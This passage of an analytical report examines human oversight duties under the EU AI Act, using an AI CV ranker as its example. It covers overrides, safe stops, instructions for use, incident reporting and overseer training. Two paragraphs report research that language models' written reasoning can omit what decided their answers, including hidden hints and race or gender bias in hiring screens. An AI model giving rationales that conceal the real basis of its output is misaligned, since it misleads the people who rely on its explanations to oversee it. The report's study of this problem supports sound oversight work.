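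Bansal and colleagues (2021) found much the same outside medicine. When people judged the tone of reviews or answered law-school test questions, explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations could reduce over-reliance on AI. Across five experiments, 731 participants solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI that suggested the way out. The effect of explanations depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake.

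Both groups of results make sense if explanations help mainly when they make an answer easier to check. Someone shown a route through a maze can trace it to see whether it reaches the exit, but a clinician who reads which symptoms led to a recommendation still cannot tell whether the drug will work. Ranking applicants looks more like prescribing, because nobody can quickly verify that one person will do a job better than another. Some parts of a ranking are easy to check, though. If the ranker marks an applicant down for lacking a forklift licence, the vendor could link that claim to the relevant lines of the CV, and the recruiter could spot any mistake in seconds. A bar chart of feature weights is much less likely to reveal such a mistake.

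A model's written reasoning can also look complete while leaving out what decided the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of cases, and that of DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these percentages may be out of date.

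Karvonen and Marks (2025) found the same gap in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they had leading language models screen job applicants and added realistic details such as a company's description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by race and gender by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models could infer these traits from information such as the college a candidate had attended. Their written reasoning gave no sign of the bias, so a recruiter could not have detected it by reading the rationales.

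The vendor is well placed to run this kind of test before the sale. It can take a few hundred CVs, change only the name or the college, and count how often the score changes but the rationale doesn't mention the change to the CV. An employer sees each applicant once, so it has no altered copy to compare. A vendor that offers written rationales as its interpretation tool without running such a test can hardly show that they help anyone to "correctly interpret" a score.

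### Overriding a result

Under Article 14(4)(d), overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. These acts need different controls. To disregard a score, a recruiter needs a way to work through an application without it. Overriding means replacing the result, for example by moving an applicant onto the shortlist. Reversing means undoing something that has already taken effect, such as a rejection letter. No software can fully reverse a rejection if the applicant has since accepted another job, so the vendor may need to build in a delay before letters go out.

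When applicants are ranked for 50 interview places, moving one into the top 50 pushes another out. An interface that shows only the applicant who moved up hides who lost a place.

Overrides must also last. The automated flight control system of the Boeing 737 MAX sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly, and pilots, who were poorly trained and had little insight into the system, struggled to override it. In the two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the system pushed the nose down again after the pilots had countered it. On a smaller scale, a CV ranker that recalculates all scores overnight could wipe out the corrections recruiters made the day before.

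Sometimes people can override a system, but its display doesn't help them judge when they should. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category. The European Union paper reports that the way the system presented its results made it hard for them to judge whether a category was right for a particular job seeker. It adds that advisers had heavy workloads and managers who discouraged changes.

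### Stopping in a safe state

Point (e) requires that overseers can intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". According to *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the Polish legal publication In Principle, recital 73 of the Act adds that high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that they cannot override and that make them respond to human intervention. AESIA wants every system to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a business continuity plan for restoring the process that depended on the system.

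An overseer who knows that stopping a CV ranker creates a large backlog will be slow to stop it, even though nobody is physically at risk. If the ranker is off for three days and 3,000 applications build up, clearing them at five minutes each takes recruiters 250 hours, or more than six weeks of one person's work.

A badly designed stop can make matters worse. If rejection letters go out automatically every evening unless a recruiter intervenes, halting only the model leaves the mailing system running, and that evening's letters will contain the errors that led someone to stop it. A safe state for the ranking system would hold all outgoing decisions, keep accepting applications, mark existing scores as suspended and show recruiters the files without the scores. The stop should also work for one employer at a time. Otherwise a single customer could halt hiring at every company that uses the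 vendor's servers.

The question is much harder for medical devices. AESIA's main example is a smart insulin pump, where a doctor approves each dose the system proposes. AESIA's "immediate deactivation" could be dangerous for a pump that delivers insulin continuously, because a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without insulin. Falling back to a modest preset rate and sounding an alarm might be safer. But if the patient's blood sugar is already dropping too low, the safe course is to deliver no insulin. The pump therefore has no single safe state, and its designers have to specify which fallback applies under which readings.

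In transport, the natural fallback is to hand control to a person, who may not be ready for it. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice disrupted the airspeed readings over the Atlantic and the autopilot disengaged, as designed. The pilots, suddenly flying manually, misread the situation and stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. A car at 100 km/h covers about 140 metres in the five seconds a distracted driver might need to take over. A driverless car therefore needs to be able to pull over by itself, because neither switching itself off nor braking to a halt in the fast lane would leave it in a safe state.

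Engineers often approach these problems by defining a system's states and the transitions between them. A draft technical specification on the controllability of AI systems from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC takes this approach, with separate clauses on states and transitions. For the ranker, the vendor might define running, paused and manual states, then decide who can trigger each change and what must happen before scoring resumes.

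### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) goes further than the rest of the article, because it uses the product to limit what the deployer may do. It applies to remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. The provider's oversight measures must be "such as to ensure" that the deployer does not act on a match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately checked and confirmed it.

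A second reviewer catches more mistakes when they check separately from the first. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If they work independently, both will confirm only 1% of false matches. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and copies it half of the time, both will confirm 5.5%. Requiring two confirmations also loses more genuine matches. If each reviewer, working independently, mistakenly rejects 10% of them, the rule loses 19%. For a stadium that uses cameras to look for banned fans, that may be a reasonable tradeoff for stopping fewer innocent people at the gate.

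AESIA treats the two-person check mainly as a procedure the organisation must include in its governance model. A provider could instead build it into the software, so that no match reaches the security staff until two separate accounts have confirmed it. This stronger version fits the wording of Article 14(5) better, because an instruction in a manual can do little to "ensure" that two people check the match.

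The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so national legislators can remove the check where an error may do the most harm.

### The draft standard on human oversight

Providers will look to a harmonised standard for much of the detail that Article 14 leaves out. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are preparing one for human oversight, prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a draft). According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, it provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for all sectors, and is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

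When AESIA finished its guide in December 2025, a single draft covered human oversight, logging and transparency. Human oversight now has its own document. Part 1 covers only logging and went out for comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after its due date, according to the entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The human oversight draft followed in the summer.

The table of contents published by Germany's standards institute in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) follows Article 14 closely and adds several things:

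- **Risk scenarios and reaction time.** Providers tie oversight measures to particular risks and to the time available for a reaction. There is a clause for cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and another on overload and conflict.
- **Types of measure.** The draft distinguishes retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring.
- **Measures left to the deployer.** These have their own conditions and a clause on "limitations on residual risk", which could help to prevent another Watson.
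- **Intervention functions.** Disregarding, overriding, reversing and moving to a safe state each have a separate clause.
- **Biometric identification.** The headings include "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" and mechanisms to keep reviewers independent.

There are also clauses on testing for automation bias, on training material, and on what the instructions for use must contain.

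None of the three types of measure requires a person to approve every decision. But for high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when the volume is high, and it is wary of systems that act first and let people correct them later. A vendor could satisfy both the draft and AESIA by offering a compulsory approval step, then adding alerts and reviews that show whether people are really checking what they approve. If the vendor had to choose, the draft's approach fits the evidence on rubber-stamping better, although AESIA's makes sense where a wrong decision is hard to undo. AESIA describes its advice as a stopgap until the harmonised standards arrive.

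Providers cannot yet rely on the draft. DIN published the English version on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. The committee must now deal with the comments before the standard can go forward. A formal vote would normally follow, but the European standards organisations decided in October 2025 to allow direct publication if the enquiry vote is positive, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). The Official Journal would then still have to cite the standard. As of early December 2026, the draft does not appear to have moved beyond the enquiry, and the duties for the CV ranker start in less than a year.

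ISO/IEC is also drafting *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (42105), which builds on the controllability specification and reached the enquiry stage in November 2025. It applies to all types of organisations, so employers as well as vendors could use it. Following it would not give a provider the presumption of compliance that comes with following a cited European standard.

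## Instructions for use and the flow of information between provider and deployer

The employer learns mainly from the instructions for use which oversight measures the vendor built into the CV ranker and which it left to recruiters. Article 13 of the AI Act sets out what providers must include in these instructions, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow them. Information also has to go back to the vendor after the sale, because the employer knows whom it finally invites and hires.

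### What the instructions must contain

The European Commission's *Article 13* page requires instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and understandable to deployers. Keeping them concise will be difficult because Article 13(3) has a long list of what they must contain at a minimum. The right-hand column gives invented examples for the CV ranker.

| What the provider must include | What the ranker's instructions might contain |
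|---|---|
| Its identity and contact details | An address for reporting faults |
| The intended purpose | Ranking applicants for office jobs, from CVs in English or German |
| The accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to expect, and what may affect them | "5% of verdicts were wrong in our tests; scanned CVs do worse" |
| Known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | A warning against rejecting everyone below a fixed score |
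| Technical features that help explain the output, and information for interpreting it | What a score of 70 means, and how to open the explanation |
| Performance for specific persons or groups, "when appropriate" | Selection rates for women and men |
| Specifications for input data, or relevant information about training and test data, "when appropriate" | Accepted file types; the countries the training CVs came from |
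| Changes already planned at the conformity assessment | Retraining every three months |
| The human oversight measures | How to reverse a score; which low-ranked files to sample |
| Computing needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | The date on which support ends |
| How to collect, store and interpret the logs, "where relevant" | How to export the original scores |

The words "when appropriate" give providers some discretion over whether to report performance for particular groups. A vendor of hiring software could hardly argue that results for women and men are irrelevant to its customers. It may have no figures for ethnic groups, since CVs seldom state ethnicity, but in that case the manual should tell the employer that nobody has tested how the software performs across them.

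A single accuracy figure doesn't help an overseer much. Suppose the ranker gets 50 of 1,000 verdicts wrong, and 23 of those errors fall on the 100 scanned CVs. Its error rate is then 23% on scans and 3% on the rest. The recruiter from the earlier calculation, who catches 40% of wrong verdicts and overturns 10% of correct ones, would catch about nine errors among the scans and introduce about eight. Among the other 900 CVs, they would catch about 11 errors and introduce about 87. If the manual gives this breakdown, the employer can see where its recruiters can help and where they will probably do damage.

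Sometimes the provider doesn't have the information either. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at an Italian bank on a hiring system that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. The company that builds the hiring system remains responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but it may not be able to get the technical details it needs from the model's developer. According to Punzi and colleagues, the deployer then lacks those details too and may struggle to oversee the system. They propose a checklist of questions for providers but have not yet evaluated it empirically.

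### How complete real documentation is

The best evidence on documentation comes from medicine and is discouraging. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr and colleagues (2024) looked for public information on 14 CE-marked AI products for radiology. They scored each product on 55 questions about its development, testing, ethics and limits, giving half a point for partial answers. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Vendors published particularly little about training data and the limits of use for different groups of patients.

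Public summaries of AI medical devices in the United States have similar gaps. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covers the summaries of 692 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, and 81.6% did not report their ages.

Neither study examined the manuals that come with the products, and a hospital may receive much more than the public does. The scores therefore can't show how many vendors would breach Article 13. But the missing items are largely the ones an overseer needs. Medical devices have faced checks before sale for decades and hiring software has not, so the documentation for hiring software is unlikely to be better. An employer would benefit from comparing the ranker's manual with Article 13(3) before it buys.

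Developers of the underlying models leave similar gaps. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Model cards are short descriptions that developers publish with their models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on limitations and evaluation far less often.

### How far the instructions bind the deployer

Under Article 26(1), deployers must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they use the system in accordance with the instructions. A private company's manual thus gains some legal force over its customers. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's other duties under EU and national law, so if following the manual would breach discrimination law, the employer must obey the law. The same paragraph protects the employer's freedom to organise its own resources, but that freedom doesn't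 extend to dropping a measure such as the sampling of low-ranked files.

Some instructions are too vague to follow. If a manual's only oversight measure is that "qualified staff should review results where appropriate", the vendor has probably breached Article 13, which requires clear and complete instructions. The employer must still appoint competent overseers, but Article 26(5) requires it to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so a regulator would struggle to show that it had monitored too little. Some customers may even prefer such a manual because it gives them nothing specific to do.

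A careful employer would ask the vendor in writing for the missing details and set its own rule in the meantime. The vendor could fix the problem with a few sentences. For example, it could tell employers to compare the shares of women and men above the cut-off every month, and to stop using the scores and send the vendor the logs if the gap exceeds a stated size.

The opposite problem arises when the instructions require more than the employer can do. If recruiters must read all 950 rejected applications in full every day, at five minutes each, the work takes about 79 hours a day, which is impossible for an employer with two recruiters. The employer would have only a weak argument that reading a sample is an "appropriate" measure for a small firm under Article 26(1), because "appropriate" describes the steps it takes to follow the instructions and does not let it rewrite them. It would have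 to add staff, use the ranker for fewer vacancies or ask the vendor to approve a lighter measure. If none of these works, it should not use the ranker.

The vendor cannot rely on such an instruction for protection either. Under Article 14(3), any measure the vendor leaves to the deployer must be appropriate for the deployer to implement. A vendor that sells to firms with two recruiters can foresee that they will skip most of the reading. Because the software runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may also be able to see from its records that nobody opens the files.

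The Commission may settle some of these questions. In its November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus, it promised guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers, and separate guidelines on post-market monitoring.

### What the deployer must report

Article 26(5) requires the employer to monitor the ranker and report what it finds. Whom it must tell depends on how serious the problem is. The market surveillance authority in the table is the national body that checks compliance with the AI Act and enforces it.

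| What the employer finds | Whom it must tell | When | Must it suspend use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information relevant to the vendor's own monitoring, such as a rise in overrides | The vendor | No fixed time | No |
| Reason to think that using the ranker as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | The vendor or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | Without undue delay | Yes |
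| A serious incident | The vendor first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately | No separate rule, but the incident will often reveal a risk that requires it |

The threshold for suspension is fairly low, since the employer needs only a "reason to consider" that the ranker "may" present a risk, not proof that it discriminates. But the employer must also report the fault, which may have made its own hiring unlawful. A rejected applicant could later use the report as evidence, so some employers will be tempted not to check the system closely.

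Two groups of deployers have lighter duties. Financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. Police forces need not give providers sensitive operational data, so providers of policing systems may learn least about errors that can lead to an arrest.

### What the provider does with the reports

According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses data on how the AI system performs throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to evaluate whether the AI system still meets the high-risk requirements. Those requirements include human oversight, so the vendor should check both whether recruiters still use the controls and how accurate the scores are. One aim of the monitoring, according to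 the European Commission's *Recital 155* page, is to let providers improve their systems and correct faults in good time.

The provider must follow a written monitoring plan. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have dropped the harmonised plan, but the final law requires the Commission to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The duties for hiring tools start three months later, so providers will probably have to draft their plans without the template.

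Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. For a CV ranker, the relevant category is fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with these rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

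The rule still covers such a case when a recruiter is involved. The European Commission considers a system an indirect cause when it discards well-qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity and the employer pursues only those who passed. The Commission would not count incidents that result from unexpected errors by the people using the system. A recruiter trusting the ranking too much is hardly an unexpected error, since the Act includes a warning about this, even though a vendor may be tempted to describe every failure of oversight that way.

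The European Commission's *Article 73* page lists the deadlines for reporting an incident. The provider must report to the authority as soon as it has established that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means unlawful conduct that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. A ranker that excluded women across Europe could well fall under the two-day limit.

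The European Commission's draft would give the deployer 24 hours to tell the provider about an incident. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer would have to take over the provider's reporting duties. It is less clear what happens if the deployer does not tell the provider, because the provider's 15-day reporting deadline would run from the moment it becomes aware of the incident. A deployer that waited a month would breach its own duty, but the provider's deadline would not yet have started.

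After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples of such alterations include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. A vendor with hundreds of customers will want to repair a biased ranker immediately, so it should notify the authority first and keep a copy of the faulty version. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

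The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September 2025, and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that Latvia's central bank updated after the Omnibus, still lists the guidance as a draft.

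### When the overseer sees 75% and the provider promised 80%

The earlier example of ten women and ten men, in which the vendor makes an 80% promise on selection rates, shows how these duties interact. Laux and Ruschemeier take it from *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024), which treats oversight as a problem of detecting signals. When three women and four men are invited, the recruiter can easily calculate the ratio of 75% but still has to judge whether it is a sign of unfairness.

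Whether the threshold binds the recruiter depends partly on where it appears in the manual. If it describes the product's performance, it is a promise from the vendor to the employer and doesn't require anything of the recruiter. The vendor could instead list it among the oversight measures, for instance by requiring a review of any shortlist that falls below 80%. Article 26(1) would then oblige the employer to carry out the review, but the recruiter could still conclude that the shortlist was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier also think the vendor's measure does not bind the overseer. In their view, Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights, so the overseer has to consider EU non-discrimination law instead.

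The threshold is useless in this case. With ten women and ten men applying for seven interview places, the most even split is four to three, so every possible shortlist breaks the vendor's rule. A random draw would select three women or fewer half the time. A recruiter who treated each breach as proof of bias would flag nearly every small vacancy.

The vendor is in a much better position than any single employer to find out whether the ranker is biased. Suppose that 100 employers each invite three of ten women and four of ten men. No single employer can tell bias from luck, but together they have invited 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men. If the ranker treated both sexes alike, a gap that large would arise only a few times in a million. Employers therefore have a strong reason to send the vendor their figures even when nothing looks wrong. The vendor also needs to know which applicants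 are women. If it removes names and gender from CVs to prevent bias, it may be unable to detect any that remains unless employers keep that information separately.

EU law forbids an employer to treat a woman worse because of her sex. It also forbids an apparently neutral criterion that puts women at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Neither test sets a fixed ratio like the 80% in the vendor's rule. That figure comes from the United States, where federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, EU law has so far relied less on statistics and more on context and judicial intuition.

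Meeting the vendor's rule therefore does not determine whether a shortlist is lawful. A shortlist that breaks the rule can be lawful, for example if a smaller share of the female applicants than of the male applicants hold a licence that the job really requires. If the ranker marks down career breaks and selects 33% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 82.5%, which meets the rule, but a court could still find that the penalty puts women at a disadvantage the employer cannot justify. An employer that rejects even one applicant because she is pregnant breaks the law whatever the ratio is.

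The recruiter should also hesitate to correct the figure by hand. Inviting an eighth person would make the split four to four, but choosing her because she is a woman might disadvantage a better-qualified man, and EU law permits such positive action only within limits. It would be safer to reopen the files of both women and men near the cut-off and check whether the ranker placed any of them wrongly.

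The vendor's performance claims matter for reporting. The European Commission's draft defines a malfunction to include a system's failure to achieve the performance that the provider stated in its technical documentation. If the vendor stated 80% there and the pooled figure is 75%, the ranker has malfunctioned, even if no court has found discrimination. The vendor would have to report a serious incident only if the malfunction also led to a large-scale breach of fundamental rights law. Three women and four men at one employer are far too few for that, but the 2,000 applicants across 100 employers might be enough.

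## What the deployer must do: people, training, authority and time

The employer can only report faults that its recruiters notice. The AI Act does not define the competence, training, authority and support that Article 26(2) requires for overseers, so the employer has to work out what each one means for its own staff.

### Competence

Competence is the ability to tell whether an output is right and to know what to do if it is wrong. For the CV ranker, this takes knowledge of the job and the tool, and few people have both. A recruiter who has hired nurses for 20 years knows which foreign diplomas are equivalent but may not know that the ranker does badly on scanned CVs. An IT analyst may know about the problem with scanned CVs but not which diplomas are equivalent.

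An employer fails this requirement if it assigns its warehouse recruiter to oversee an AI system that ranks nurses. He can open every file, but he can't assess the nurses well enough to check the score, so he will either accept it or guess.

Professional experience may not be enough to oversee AI. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic research centre ZEW, said that judges have plenty of judicial training, but that there is little research on how to improve their judgement of AI advice (Andrews, *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*).

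The overseer need not be an employee, since Article 26(2) refers only to "natural persons". *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) reports that some companies have let senior staff go, then rehired them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. These contractors may be the most competent people available, but it is doubtful whether they have enough standing in the company to stop the software.

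### Training and the amended rule on AI literacy

Training teaches staff what experience of the job does not, such as what a score of 70 means and how to reverse a result. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) that seven law enforcement agencies had started using these services without requiring any training. Their staff made about 60,000 searches while no training was required. The FBI recommended a course for one service, but only 10 of the 196 staff who used that service had completed the course. Someone who doesn't know that the software returns a list of similar faces may mistake the first face for an identification.

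Article 4 of the AI Act sets a separate duty on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge staff need to use AI systems with awareness of their limits and risks. It covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, and has applied since February 2025. Originally, they had to ensure, to the best of their ability, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy.

The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty in July 2026. Under the text on the Future of Life Institute page, companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. Companies must consider what these people already know, where they will use the system, and whom it will affect, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

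The Commission's proposal went further by removing the companies' duty and only telling the Commission and the member states to encourage literacy, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Parliament rejected this and proposed the "support" wording, which the final text follows almost word for word.

Article 26(2) still seems to set a higher standard for overseers than Article 4 sets for staff in general. It requires the employer to assign people who *have* the necessary competence and training, whereas Article 4 requires only that the employer help people learn. The sentence that rules out a guarantee refers to "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4, and the Omnibus did not change Article 26(2). Recital 91 of the Act also says that overseers should have "an adequate level of AI literacy".

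The training duties in Articles 4 and 26(2) cover different groups. Article 4 may reach thousands of employees who use a chatbot now and then, while Article 26(2) concerns the few people who oversee a high-risk system. A company could object that a strict reading of Article 26(2) brings back a training burden the EU meant to lighten, but that reading would apply only to the smaller group.

For example, an hour-long online course might satisfy Article 4 for the whole human resources department. But if a recruiter finishes it and still thinks that a score of 70 means a 70% chance of doing the job well, the employer should not make her an overseer. The employer should therefore check what people have learned, for instance by testing them on old applications with known errors.

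### Authority: the UnitedHealth case

Authority means that the overseer can overrule the system without being penalized for it. An employer can grant the power to overrule in a job description and undo it with a performance target. Patients and journalists accuse the US health insurer UnitedHealth of something very similar.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how many days of nursing-home rehabilitation a patient would need. According to *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024), an article about an investigation by the health news site STAT, naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days, and later within 1%. Physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed longer. STAT's summary on the Online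 Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* page adds that employees who did not keep close to the predictions faced dismissal.

A margin of 1% leaves almost no room for judgement. On a predicted stay of 20 days, it is less than five hours. If the target applied to the combined stays of 20 such patients, their manager would have four days to share among them. One patient who needed five more days would exceed the allowance, unless another patient left early.

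UnitedHealth disputes this account. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025) that only medical directors make coverage decisions, following the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. It said staff use the naviHealth tool to suggest care and help families plan.

Patients and their families sued in November 2023. The *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion to deviate from the model. In February 2025 the judge found that federal law barred most of the claims, but he let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had said in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the main question now is whether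 they did.

The plaintiffs have since won access to evidence about how much freedom the staff had. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors. The company must also produce records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict, but not the source code. The court did not decide whether the program made coverage decisions.

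No court has yet ruled on that question. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected patients. The case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

The 90% error rate that many press reports give for nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that patients overturned, as the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The complaint says only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and they probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, so the evidence does not support a 90% error rate for the tool. Still, a high reversal rate should prompt a company to check whether its reviewers are free to disagree with the software.

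An employer could create the same problem with the CV ranker by rating recruiters on how many vacancies they fill from the top 50. The employer may have good reason to worry about overrides, since recruiters who overturn too many correct results make the ranking worse. But a target for agreement discourages good overrides along with bad ones. A better check would be for a second recruiter to judge a sample of the disputed files without seeing the score or the first recruiter's decision.

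### Support and the arithmetic of time

The organisation must also give overseers the support they need to use their competence, training and authority. This includes working tools, access to someone who understands the system and, above all, time. The Act does not specify how much time, but the employer can calculate it.

Suppose the employer wants a recruiter to spend three minutes on each of the day's 1,000 applications. That takes 50 hours, or about seven people working 7.5 hours each. If the employer assigns only one person, that person has 27 seconds for each application, including the time to open the file.

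This still leaves out the extra time it takes to disagree. Accepting a ranking takes one click, while an override may require the recruiter to reread the file and write down a reason. If this adds ten minutes per override, the recruiter from the earlier calculation, who overturns 115 verdicts a day, needs another 19 hours each day.

| What the recruiters review | Reading | Overrides | Total | People needed |
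|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 applications, 3 minutes each | 50 hours | 19 hours | 69 hours | 9 to 10 |
| 100 flagged applications and 20 random ones, 3 minutes each | 6 hours | 3.5 hours | 9.5 hours | 1 to 2 |
| All 1,000 applications, one person | 7.5 hours | No time left | 7.5 hours | 1 |

In the third arrangement, which is the cheapest, each override takes the recruiter as long as about 22 other applications, so a recruiter who has to finish the list by evening will learn not to disagree. Twenty-seven seconds is also too little time to judge whether ten years in one job make up for a missing degree. The arrangement would still look the most thorough on an organisation chart, because a person sees every file.

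A firm with two recruiters could manage the second arrangement. It depends on how well the vendor's tool chooses the 100 files and on the employer keeping the random sample of 20, which is its only check on the other 900.

Cigna, another American insurer, faces a lawsuit over much faster reviews. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. At that speed, a recruiter would finish the day's 1,000 applications in 17 minutes. The plaintiffs asked a federal court in California on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Cigna has described PxDx as simple sorting technology, not AI. Whether or not it is AI, a doctor who has one second per claim cannot be using medical judgement on each one.

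Overseers with too much work may also hand it back to a machine. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded chatbot answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do it. An employer that gives its recruiters 27 seconds per file should expect some of them to paste CVs into a chatbot.

The system's logs can show whether overseers had enough time. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. The CV ranker runs on the vendor's servers, so the employer's contract should give it access to the logs. If the logs show 1,000 confirmations by one person in a day, the employer will struggle to argue that it provided the necessary support.

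### How staff use their authority

The best-known field study of overrides concerns child protection. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a statistical tool that scores reports of suspected child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Hotline workers see the score and decide whether the county should investigate. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to.

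For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers had information that the tool lacked, such as what the caller had said.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) studied four years of decisions in the same county. If the county had followed the tool alone, it would have investigated reports about Black and white children at rates 20 percentage points apart. The workers' decisions reduced that gap to 9 points.

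These findings are dated, since the tool was much simpler than current systems and the fault arose in its early years. They are still some of the strongest evidence that ordinary staff can correct a system when they have information it lacks and real permission to act.

In hiring, by contrast, evidence suggests that human overrides can make decisions worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test gave managers a recommendation on each applicant, which they could ignore. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who hired against the recommendation more often made worse hires, as measured by how long they stayed in the job. This suggests that many overrides came from bias or mistakes.

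Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a similar pattern among American bail judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They appeared to rely more on relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

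Article 26(2) requires the employer to give authority to whomever it assigns, but the employer may choose whom to assign, and the bail study suggests that this choice matters a great deal. The employer could have ten recruiters judge a few hundred past applications whose outcomes it knows, and assign as overseers those whose overrides improved the results. The test would have to include some applicants whom the ranker scored low but the employer hired anyway, because otherwise the employer can't tell which rejections were wrong.

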